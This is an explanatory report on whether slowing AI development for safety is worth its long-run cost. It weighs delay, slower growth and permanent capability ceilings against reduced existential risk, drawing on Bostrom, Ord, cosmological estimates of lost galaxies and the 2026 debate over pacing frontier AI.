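# The long-run cost of slowing AI development for safety

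## What is being traded: delay, completeness and risk

Many AI researchers, and since 2026 the heads of several large AI companies, want to slow the development of artificial intelligence so that work on its safety can keep up. They are mainly concerned about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, and they fear that building it badly would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. A constraint on AI, whether a law, a treaty or a company's own policy, may make such a catastrophe less likely, but it will usually also delay the benefits of advanced AI and may permanently prevent some of them. People who agree about the dangers still disagree, sometimes by decades, about how long a delay is worth accepting.

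### The case against waiting

Waiting would most immediately harm people who are alive now. Some 170,000 of them die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might bring cures for most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery may kill at once, but without it the disease will kill anyway. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because somebody who declines to play roulette walks away healthy. Even people who favour slowing down feel this urgency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls losing his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

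The numbers are much larger if we also count people not yet born. A civilisation with very advanced technology could spread beyond Earth and support enormous numbers of good lives on its reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy it could ever get to and use, starting from Earth. Those resources are already shrinking, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light.

A rule that outlived its purpose would be worse than any ordinary delay. Suppose governments ban advanced AI for ten years. Somebody has to lift the ban at the end, but by then there are agencies and treaties to enforce it, and the people who would gain most from lifting it have not been born and cannot lobby for it. If the ban stays, humanity may forgo most of what it could have become. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts as an existential risk any outcome that would "permanently and drastically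 curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A ban without end arguably fits that definition, so a safety rule could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

### The case for a safer start

Defenders of caution can accept nearly all of this and still conclude that safety is worth the delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A slightly better chance of a long future is therefore worth far more than reaching it slightly sooner. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

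The argument for delay works only if the extra time reduces the risk, just as postponing heart surgery makes sense if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In his earlier essay, he put the useful amount of extra time at a year or two. Whether that is anywhere near enough is a hard empirical question.

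The argument from size also has a gap. It shows that a delay is a small loss compared with a catastrophe, but comparing decades with billions of years does not show the same for a permanent ban. Even the firmest opponents of building superintelligence have reason to see a permanent ban as a loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually.

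### Three effects of a constraint

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents these losses with a curve whose height at each moment is the value of humanity's existence at that moment. The area under the curve is the value of the future, and the value lost through any change is the area between the old curve and the new one. A constraint on AI can shift the curve to the right, make it rise more slowly, or limit its height.

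A delay shifts the curve of progress to the right, so development follows the same course but arrives later. One example is a waiting period, a set time during which a company may not use a new AI model to build its successors. If a law imposed a 90-day wait on a single model, everything that depends on that model would arrive up to 90 days late and nothing else would change. If every model in turn had to wait, the delays would add up and start to resemble slower growth. How much is lost to a delay depends on whether it also changes when humanity ends. A year's delay means one year fewer at the height of humanity's powers if the end comes on a fixed date, but almost no loss if the end also comes a year later. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that a standard argument for speeding up progress is extremely sensitive to whether the end date moves, about which we know very little.

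A slower rate of growth is different because the lag keeps widening. One example is the "speed limit" that Amodei has suggested for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him as wanting to go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Suppose some capability would double every year, and a rule stretches the doubling time to two years. Growing sixteenfold would then take eight years instead of four, a lag of four years. Growing 256-fold would take sixteen years instead of eight, a lag of eight years. The lag stops growing only if something else, such as the limits of physics, caps the capability at the same level with or without the rule.

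A lower ceiling is a permanent limit on how much intelligence or value is ever reached. One example is a treaty that forbade any AI more capable than a human expert and was never repealed. Medicine and science could still improve under it, but whatever only a superintelligence could achieve would stay out of reach. Unlike the loss from a delay, the loss from a ceiling does not become a smaller share of the total as the future gets longer. Five years is a negligible part of a billion-year future, but a ceiling that removes a tenth of the value at every moment removes a tenth of the total value.

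A pause is a stop that is meant to end, so it starts as a delay. If it never ends, it becomes a limit on how much is ever achieved, possibly a very low one.

### Launch risk, background risk and whose lives count

Launch risk is the one-off chance that deploying superintelligence ends in catastrophe. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this kind of danger "step risk" and Ord's *The Precipice* calls it "transition risk". Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from everything else while the world waits for superintelligence. The causes include ordinary illness for an individual, and nuclear war or an engineered pandemic for the species. Background risk is small in any one year, but it accumulates. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 0.5% over five years and nearly 10% over a century.

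Delaying superintelligence can add risk as well as lose benefits. A well-built superintelligence might help avert wars and counter new bioweapons, and the world remains more exposed to these threats without it. But delay also gives safety research time to reduce the risk of launching it, whether quickly or slowly. At some point another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes, and much of the disagreement over timing is about how soon that point comes.

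How much a delay matters depends partly on ethics. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count, whether or not they would exist anyway. Extinction is then vastly worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all later lives, and a few years' delay matters very little by comparison. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist, or will exist anyway, counts. Someone who dies in the third year of a pause loses whatever superintelligence would have given her, even if others enjoy it later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a utilitarian who takes the impersonal view should always choose safety over speed, while one who takes the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a launch risk of a few percent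 could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

### A test for whether a constraint pays

The test that follows is this report's own device, not a result from the literature. It puts the pieces into one inequality, so that a reader can see which disagreements change the answer and which do not. A constraint pays if

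(1 + D/p) × (1 − wT) × (1 − bT) × (1 − q) × (1 − c) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance of a good outcome without the constraint | 0.8 |
| D | amount the constraint adds to that chance | 0.05 |
| T | years of delay | 5 |
| w | share of reachable value lost per year of delay | one billionth |
| b | yearly background risk | 0.001 |
| q | chance that the constraint becomes permanent | 0.02 |
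| c | share of value lost to a lower ceiling | 0 |

Without the constraint, the future is worth p times the value of a good outcome. With it, the chance of a good outcome rises to p + D, but the other brackets each reduce the total to account for resources lost during the delay, catastrophes that strike in the meantime, the chance that the constraint never ends, and any lasting limit it was designed to impose. Dividing the second value by the first gives the inequality. Slower growth is counted in T if the slow path eventually catches up, and in c if it never does.

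In the example, D/p is 0.0625, so the constraint improves the odds by 6.25%. Five years of lost resources reduce the result by five billionths, which is negligible. Background risk reduces it by 0.5%, and the chance of permanence, q, reduces it by 2%. The product is 1.0625 × 0.995 × 0.98, or about 1.036, so the constraint is worthwhile. If q rises above about 5%, the result falls below 1 and the constraint is no longer worthwhile.

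These numbers are illustrative. The value of w follows from Bostrom's comparison of one percentage point with 10 million years, and the others are round figures that keep the arithmetic simple. With these values, the break-even delay, meaning the longest delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, is about 40 years, and background risk determines it. If delay only lost resources, the break-even would be about 59 million years. On the impersonal view, the resources lost as stars burn therefore barely affect whether a delay is worth accepting.

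The break-even chance of permanence depends heavily on how pessimistic one is about AI. If p is only 0.2, the same five percentage points raise p by a quarter, and the constraint is still worthwhile with a chance of permanence just under 20%. Someone who puts p at 0.98 has at most two points left to gain, and a chance of permanence of about 1.5% is enough to cancel them. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a pause is to become permanent and still disagree about whether to have one. The break-even chance also depends on how bad permanence would be. The formula counts a permanent constraint as a total loss, which is harsh. If a world without superintelligence kept half of the value, the break-even chance in the original example would be about 11% instead of 5%.

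On the person-affecting view, b must include ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented these deaths, the yearly figure for b rises to almost 0.9% and the result in the example falls from 1.036 to just under 1, so the same constraint now narrowly fails.

D can also be negative. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Amodei describes one way this might happen, in which companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China and Chinese projects that have not slowed overtake them. With D at −0.05, the example gives about 0.91. A constraint that does not improve the odds cannot pass, however short the delay, because every other bracket is at most 1.

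### The 2026 debate over pacing

This became a practical question in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued the same day that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Altman admitted that safety measures "have significant costs" but thought pacing well worth them, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta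 answered that each company already has the incentive to move at a safe speed, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia that market forces make new laws unnecessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to attempt pacing sooner or later but complains that "no one knows what that means".

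## Physical estimates of what a year of delay loses

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many lives go unlived for every second that humanity waits to settle space. He concluded that humanity should put safety ahead of speed, even though the number is so large that it seems like a decisive argument for haste. His reasoning needs only a few rough estimates and simple arithmetic, and later cosmological figures mostly strengthen his conclusion.

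### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of each star to run a planet-sized computer. Bostrom borrows an estimate that such a computer would perform 10⁴² operations a second, or 10⁵⁵ across the supercluster. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating convincing surroundings for it adds little, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time. If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so each second of delay forgoes roughly 10²⁹ lives.

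For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with only biological humans. If an average star can support ten billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time, and each second of delay forgoes more than 10¹³ lives, which is more people than have ever been born. He also mentions a far higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could make good use of all the energy now going to waste, which is far beyond any known technology.

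These losses favor speed, and Bostrom grants that few charitable causes could compete with bringing settlement forward by a single second. But a catastrophe would forfeit the whole future, so comparing it with delay requires an estimate of how long that future could last. Suppose the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, or 10⁷ centuries. At 10³⁸ lives a century, the whole future contains 10⁴⁵ lives. One percentage point of existential risk therefore loses 10⁴³ lives in expectation, as many as a delay of 10⁵ centuries, or 10 million years.

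The number of lives per century appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so the result depends only on the length of the usable future. The biological version has a million billion times fewer people and gives the same 10 million years.

Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years without naming a span, and a billion years is the span that yields 10 million exactly. If the span is ten billion years, the break-even delay is 100 million. It also depends on how good the odds were to begin with. With p and D as in the earlier test, and a usable span of S years,

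break-even delay = S × D / (p + D)

With a billion-year span, going from 99% to 100% is worth 10 million years of delay, while going from 20% to 21% is worth about 48 million. The break-even figures below use the first case, which is the least favourable to delay.

### Galaxies passing out of reach

Bostrom mostly had in mind energy that burns away unused. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the loss from the expansion of space. Distant galaxies are moving away from us and, on the standard model of cosmology, speeding up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. The distance to such a galaxy therefore grows while a spacecraft travels towards it, and if the galaxy is far enough away, even light never gets there. Light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, of which there are about 20 billion.

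The sphere of reachable galaxies has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, waiting 50 million years would lose 1%, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. After about 150 billion years, the only galaxies still within reach would be the 55 in the Local Group, which includes our own and is held together by gravity.

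If each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of 50 million years, and reducing it by a hundredth of a percentage point would make up for 500,000 years. A ten-year pause would put about 30 galaxies out of reach, but raising the chance of a good outcome by two in a billion would offset that loss. Bostrom wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. That is a little too strong, since the change in probability has to be large enough to offset the delay, but nobody could measure a change in risk as small as two in a billion.

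The starlight wasted during a delay may also count as a loss, but it might not add much. Stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to exploit this would have far more energy than starlight alone could provide. Ord also points out that a traveller near the speed of light could reach 90% of the reachable galaxies within 60 billion years, while the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

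It might even be better to save the energy for later. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the surrounding temperature, and the universe is cooling, so in 500 billion years the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation as it would today. Other physicists have questioned this strategy, and Ord himself warns that hardware may never work at such temperatures. If the hardware does work, most of the lives in Bostrom's sum would be lived so far in the future that starting a few years late would hardly affect them, as long as somebody secured the matter in time.

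### If dark energy is changing

Ord assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density, and the evidence against this has grown since he wrote. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025), which combines data from a large galaxy survey and the afterglow of the Big Bang, found a departure from constancy of about three standard deviations. That is suggestive, but short of the five that physicists usually want before they claim a discovery. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests a change. The final results of another long galaxy survey also fit the standard theory imperfectly, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). The expansion of the universe is still accelerating, however, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is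 still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, describes how astronomers rejected an earlier claim that it had stopped doing so.

If dark energy gradually weakens, galaxies move out of reach more slowly and a year of delay loses less than Ord calculated. If it weakened enough to end the acceleration of the universe's expansion permanently, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could eventually reach.

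The universe might also collapse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fits the data with a simple model in which the expansion may one day reverse, and finds a 93.8% probability of the feature that leads to collapse. That probability holds only under the model and its starting assumptions. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) describes a collapse as a remote possibility. A collapse would give civilisation a deadline, so each year of delay really would be a year lost. If the deadline were a billion years away, the loss would again be Bostrom's one part in a billion.

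The opposite extreme is a "Big Rip", in which dark energy grows until it tears apart galaxies and finally atoms. Ord thinks a civilisation in such a universe might have to be much less patient. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) argues that the recent data do not imply a Big Rip, because that outcome depends on how dark energy behaves in the far future, not on a temporary phase.

### Price and benefit

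We can use physics to estimate what share of the future is lost to a year's delay, but not to judge whether that future is worth having. Bostrom assumes that the extra lives would be good ones, and that a life counts no less because many others exist or because it comes later. He thinks his conclusion would still hold if these assumptions were loosened somewhat, but the number of galaxies lost won't persuade people who doubt that value keeps growing with resources.

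We also can't use physics to determine whether delay makes a catastrophe less likely. If it makes one more likely, delay is a bad choice however few galaxies we lose by waiting. Someone who wants to build superintelligence as fast as possible can therefore accept every number above and still argue that pauses are dangerous. I think this is a much better argument for speed than the three lost galaxies.

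### From AI to spacecraft

All these estimates concern the date when settlement begins, and a law that delays AI by a year might not delay settlement by a year. *Eternity in six hours*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), gives the most detailed account of how settlement could begin. It assumes that humanity will eventually have both capable AI and machines that can copy themselves.

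Their plan begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. Machines use the power to mine the planet, turn the material into mirrors and solar collectors, and launch these into orbit around the sun. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining. Processing each batch takes five years, but the growth is exponential, and the whole planet is dismantled after 31 years. The collectors then power launchers that fire probes at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries rockets to slow it down and a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself on arrival. Even the most energy-intensive version needs only six hours of the sun's output. If the machine has to weigh 500 tons instead, the launches could take up to 11,400 years of that output, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale.

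If something like this is right, settlement could begin within decades of the necessary AI, and a one-year delay in AI would delay settlement by almost a full year. But the start date could instead depend on political agreement to build the launchers, which may take centuries, or on how long it is wise to wait for better probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 80% of the speed of light could reach 762 million galaxies, and those launched at 99% could reach 4.1 billion. A civilisation that had to wait 100 million years for the faster probes would lose about 2% of the galaxies they could have reached, but would still reach more than five times as many as it would with the slower probes.

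A year of delay in AI could also set settlement back by more than a year, if the interruption scattered research teams or destroyed skills that took a long time to rebuild. If each year of delay set settlement back by a century, the loss per year of delay would rise to one part in 50 million, and reducing risk by one percentage point would still be worth half a million years of delay.

### Whether settlement is possible

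Nobody has sent a probe to another star. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of a grenade. They allow for this by assuming 40 probes per galaxy, but if there were ten times as many large grains, getting beyond the Local Group would become problematic. They also consider that technology may be much more limited than they assume, and that no machine may be able to travel so far and still work when it arrives.

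The speed at which a civilisation can travel hardly affects the share of reachable matter it loses with each year of delay. A civilisation limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at light speed, but Ord finds that it would lose nearly the same proportion each year. If humanity could never leave the Local Group, it would lose nothing to the expansion of space, because gravity holds those galaxies together. The stars would still burn down, but very slowly.

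*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years. If humanity never leaves Earth, a year of delay loses a little under one billionth of the time available, which is almost exactly the ratio behind Bostrom's 10 million years. His conclusion therefore depends on humanity lasting for a very long time, but not on space travel.

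### Rival civilisations

Hanson and his co-authors write mainly about other civilisations that may be expanding towards us, and treat Earth's habitability as a side issue. These civilisations could be the best physical reason to hurry, because they may take galaxies much sooner than the expansion of space, which puts galaxies out of our reach at a slow and predictable rate. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have colonised parts of it before we could get there.

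Hanson and colleagues ask why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. If advanced life can appear only after several very unlikely evolutionary steps, its chance of appearing rises steeply with time. With six such steps, their middle estimate, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. Most stars will outlast the sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most advanced life should appear long after us.

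"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that civilisations like ours have a deadline to appear. Some civilisations expand quickly and take over the space around them, which prevents new ones from arising there. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before the space around them was filled. The paper estimates the number of unlikely evolutionary steps behind a civilisation like ours from Earth's history, and the rate at which expanding civilisations appear from the date of our own arrival. It infers their speed from the absence of visible aliens. If they expanded slowly, we should see huge regions of sky that they had altered, whereas civilisations expanding at more than half the speed of light would usually arrive soon after their light did.

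On these estimates, expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The upper figure is 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's sphere.

If neighbouring civilisations limit how much space we can reach, a year of delay loses less in absolute terms but can lose a larger share, because our neighbours take some of the space we would have reached first. Suppose we and our neighbours expand at the same speed and would meet after M years. If we start a year late, the border lies half a year's travel closer to us. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so we lose about 3/(2M) of our territory. This rough calculation probably overstates the loss, because it ignores the expansion of space and treats all our neighbours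 as being as close as the nearest.

A year's delay loses about one part in 1.3 billion if a meeting comes in 2 billion years, and one part in 130 million if it comes in 200 million years. Hanson and colleagues give detailed figures for two scenarios. The more crowded one includes a 1% chance of a meeting within about 6 million years, in which case a year's delay loses one part in 4 million.

| What limits the future | Share lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Delay worth a hundredth of a point |
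|---|---|---|---|
| A usable span of a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years | 100,000 years |
| Expansion of space | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 500,000 years |
| Rivals met in 2 billion years | 1 in 1.3 billion | 13 million years | 130,000 years |
| Rivals met in 200 million years | 1 in 130 million | 1.3 million years | 13,000 years |
| Rivals met in 6 million years | 1 in 4 million | 40,000 years | 400 years |

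I would not put much weight on the exact dates. Hanson and colleagues call their model especially simple and doubt that it represents reality exactly. It assumes that all these civilisations expand at one speed, that they never die out unless another displaces them, that our own date of arrival is typical, and that we would notice them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the last assumption. A search for galaxies that give off large amounts of waste heat found no obvious cases, but it would have missed machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien territory looks only subtly different from empty space, we cannot infer from an apparently empty sky how fast aliens expand.

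Civilisations we have not detected could reduce the loss from delay, because we cannot lose a galaxy that they have already taken. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. None has visibly done so. This might mean that expanding civilisations are rare and we have little competition. But it might also be a selection effect of the kind Hanson and colleagues describe, since we would probably not exist if another civilisation had come here first.

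On the impersonal view of ethics, there is no obvious reason to leave out alien lives. If aliens reached a galaxy first and filled it with lives as good as those our descendants would have lived there, no value would be lost. Otherwise, the loss is the difference in value between what we would have done with the galaxy and what they would do with it. That difference might be large or small, and might even be a gain.

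A ten-year delay would lose as much as one percentage point of existential risk only if each year of delay lost 0.1% of the future's value. That is 4,000 times the worst figure in the table, which is for a race with close neighbours. No cosmological effect comes near that loss, but a lasting extinction risk of 0.1% a year could, because it would cut humanity's expected future to about a thousand years.

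## Later, slower or less: how different losses add up over time

Counting lost galaxies measures only the loss from arriving later. A safety rule might instead slow progress for a long time, or cap what AI can ever do, and comparing these losses requires a common scale. One such scale is Ord's curve of humanity's value over time, where the value of the whole future is the curve's average height multiplied by its length. The height can represent happiness alone, or happiness together with knowledge, art and a healthy natural world, as long as value is roughly measurable and adds up over time.

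### Four changes and their opposites

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes four idealised ways to improve the curve. An advancement moves the whole future earlier by some number of years. A speed-up compresses the future, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, as saving a work of art might. An enhancement raises it by the same percentage at every moment, as better values might if they guided humanity permanently. Each has an opposite that makes the future worse whenever the original would make it better.

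| Change | Opposite | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if progress moves the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years | Delay | (F − N) × d | −N × d |
| Speed-up by a factor s | Slow-down | (F − A) × (1 − 1/s) × L | −A × (1 − 1/s) × L |
| Gain of g a year | Loss | g × L | g × L |
| Enhancement by a factor m | Diminution | (m − 1) × A × L | (m − 1) × A × L |

N is the value of a year now, F the value of a year at the end, A the average value of a year over the whole future, and L the length of the future in years. The formulas for advancements and for speed-ups with a fixed end are approximations that hold for small changes.

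The formula for an advancement comes from comparing the two ends of the curve. Moving the curve a year earlier removes one year at today's level. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, humanity also gains a year at the final level, and the whole effect is the difference between those two years, whatever happens in between. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity only loses the year at today's level.

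A waiting period on a single AI model is a delay in Ord's sense. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is a slow-down while it lasts and leaves a delay after governments lift it. A lower ceiling is closest to a diminution, except that it causes no loss until progress reaches it.

In the formulas, the loss from a lower ceiling grows with the length of the future, but the loss from a delay does not. Reducing existential risk has the same form as an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards.

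### Ten years late, a century of slower growth, or a lower ceiling

In an invented example, humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today, and this rises in a straight line to 100 units a year over the next thousand years. It then stays at 100 until humanity ends a million years from now, roughly how long a typical species lasts. The total is almost 100 million units.

A ten-year delay means ten years at 1 unit a year instead of 100. The loss is 990 units, or about one part in 100,000 of the total.

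Suppose instead that progress runs 1% more slowly for a century and then returns to its normal speed. After 100 years humanity is where it would otherwise have been after 99, and it stays one year behind from then on. The loss is about 94 units. Economists might use "1% slower" to mean a larger slowdown, such as growth of 2% a year instead of 3%. A century of that leaves an economy 33 years behind, and a lag of that size built up over a century would lose about 3,200 units on this curve.

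A ceiling 1% lower holds humanity at 99 units a year instead of 100. Losing one unit a year for 999,000 years adds up to about 999,000 units, a thousand times the loss from the ten-year delay.

| Constraint | Fixed end in a million years | Fixed end in 10,000 years | Progress moves the end, about a million years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years late | loses 990 | loses 990 | gains 10 |
| 1% slower for a century | loses 94 | loses 94 | gains 6 |
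| Ceiling 1% lower for good | loses 999,000 | loses 9,000 | loses 999,000 |

A permanent ceiling does more damage than the delay in any future longer than about 2,000 years. If people repeal the ceiling after 200 years, the loss is about 200 units, much less than the loss from the ten-year delay. Ord raises the same doubt about whether gains and enhancements last, since an improvement that somebody would have made later anyway is only temporary. He suspects that even the agricultural revolution merely came early in the places where it began, because people developed farming independently in at least five parts of the world. Anyone who fears that a ban on advanced AI would hold for a million years has to explain why nobody would lift it or get round it in that time.

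Delays can also be temporary. If the world catches up within a century, the total loss from the ten-year delay is less than 100 units, because humanity is behind where it would have been only while it is still far below its peak.

The ranking depends on the curve levelling off. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, a ten-year delay would make every later moment 18% worse, and delay would do as much damage as a very low ceiling. Ord thinks such growth is unlikely over very long periods. The resources of a civilisation spreading through space grow roughly with the cube of the time it has been expanding. With cubic growth, the share of total value lost to a delay is about four times the delay's share of the total time, so a delay of ten years in a million would lose about one part in 25,000 of the value.

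### When progress brings the end closer

The last column of the table reflects the argument of *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), in which Ord examines a standard economic case for faster progress. According to this case, life tends to get better as science, technology and values improve, so bringing these improvements forward by a year should make every later year better than it would have been. This reasoning works if progress continues forever, but if progress ends, the argument also has to account for what happens then. Ord compares ignoring this to running a Ponzi scheme, in which each year borrows its benefits from the next and the debt never falls due.

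Some things that could end humanity, such as the sun burning out or an asteroid or supervolcano that nobody can stop, would happen on the same date however fast progress went. Advancing progress by a year would then replace a year like this one with an extra year at the final level of development, which could be far better. Other endings come from what people do. A civilisation might invent a weapon that destroys it, use up its resources or collapse under its own bureaucracy. Advancing progress by a year then brings the end forward by a year too, so people get the same future with one year missing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

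Ord thinks that both kinds of ending are plausible and does not claim that progress is bad. He thinks that advocates of progress rarely discuss which ending is likelier. He also points out, in their favor, that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed is enough to make faster progress worthwhile on average. This is because, if x is the chance of a fixed date, each year of advancement is worth x × F − N on average, which is positive whenever x is greater than N/F. On the invented curve, where the final years are a hundred times as good as today's, a 1% chance is enough.

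### Slowing AI reverses the signs

If the end of humanity has a fixed date, slowing AI by a year replaces a year at the best level humanity would reach with another year like this one. If technological progress causes the end, the delay postpones the end too, so humanity gains a year like this one without losing any later ones. Someone convinced that humanity will eventually destroy itself with its own technology therefore has a reason to slow down even if the extra time makes nothing safer.

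But it is a weak reason for anyone with high hopes for the future. Suppose, as in the opening example, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of turning out well. If it goes badly, everyone dies at launch, so a ten-year delay gives humanity ten more years of present-day life. If it goes well, humanity follows the invented curve until a fixed end date, and the delay loses 990 units. On average the delay loses about 790 units, because ten years of present-day life are worth so much less here than ten years at the peak. Most people alive today would give those present-day years far more weight than they have in this calculation.

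On the impersonal view, a delay has to improve safety only slightly to be worthwhile. With the same numbers, raising the chance of a good outcome by eight in a million would make up for the 790 units. Ord reaches a similar ratio for a future of a million years, where advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as raising the chance of near-term survival by one in a million. He considers the improvement in survival much more achievable.

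A lower ceiling can also change when humanity ends. If the discovery that would destroy humanity lies above the ceiling, that discovery is never made. Holding humanity at 99% of its potential would then be worthwhile if it made the future more than about 1% longer. This is the best long-run argument for a permanent limit on AI, but it works only if the limit blocks the fatal technology without also blocking whatever would have protected people from other dangers.

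### Objections from advocates of progress

The danger of the present may be a reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress reduces the time humanity spends at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. Ord allows that advancing progress by a year might let humanity skip a year's worth of danger, but it might instead bring every later danger forward and leave the total risk the same. The risk from launching superintelligence would only be brought forward, since launching it a year earlier does not in itself make the launch safer. But humanity could skip a year's chance of nuclear war if a world with superintelligence would be free of that risk.

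This is a much better argument against delay than the one about reaching the good years sooner. If background risk is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end it, each extra year of waiting loses 0.1% of the future's expected value. On the invented curve, that is about 100,000 units, roughly a thousand times the loss from lateness alone. A pause can still be worthwhile, but it has to reduce launch risk by a comparable amount, not just a few parts in a million.

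Ord doubts that the protection progress might offer against natural disasters is a good reason for speed, because there is little natural risk to remove. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries and a typical mammal species lasts about 10,000, so he puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century. A ten-year delay would then expose humanity to a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The lifespan of a typical mammal species suggests a risk closer to 1 in 100,000 over those ten years, which is about the share of the future that the delay loses anyway. Ord adds that progress seems to be creating larger risks than the natural ones.

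Some people value progress for itself and think an age of discovery is worth living through whatever it leads to. The curve can include this value, since its height may count knowledge and achievement. That would make the thousand-year climb worth more, but the climb still happens after a delay. If humanity's end moves with progress, people make the same discoveries a little later. If the end date is fixed, the delay shortens the period after the climb, when there may be less left to discover. A ceiling on progress, by contrast, would prevent people from ever making the discoveries above it.

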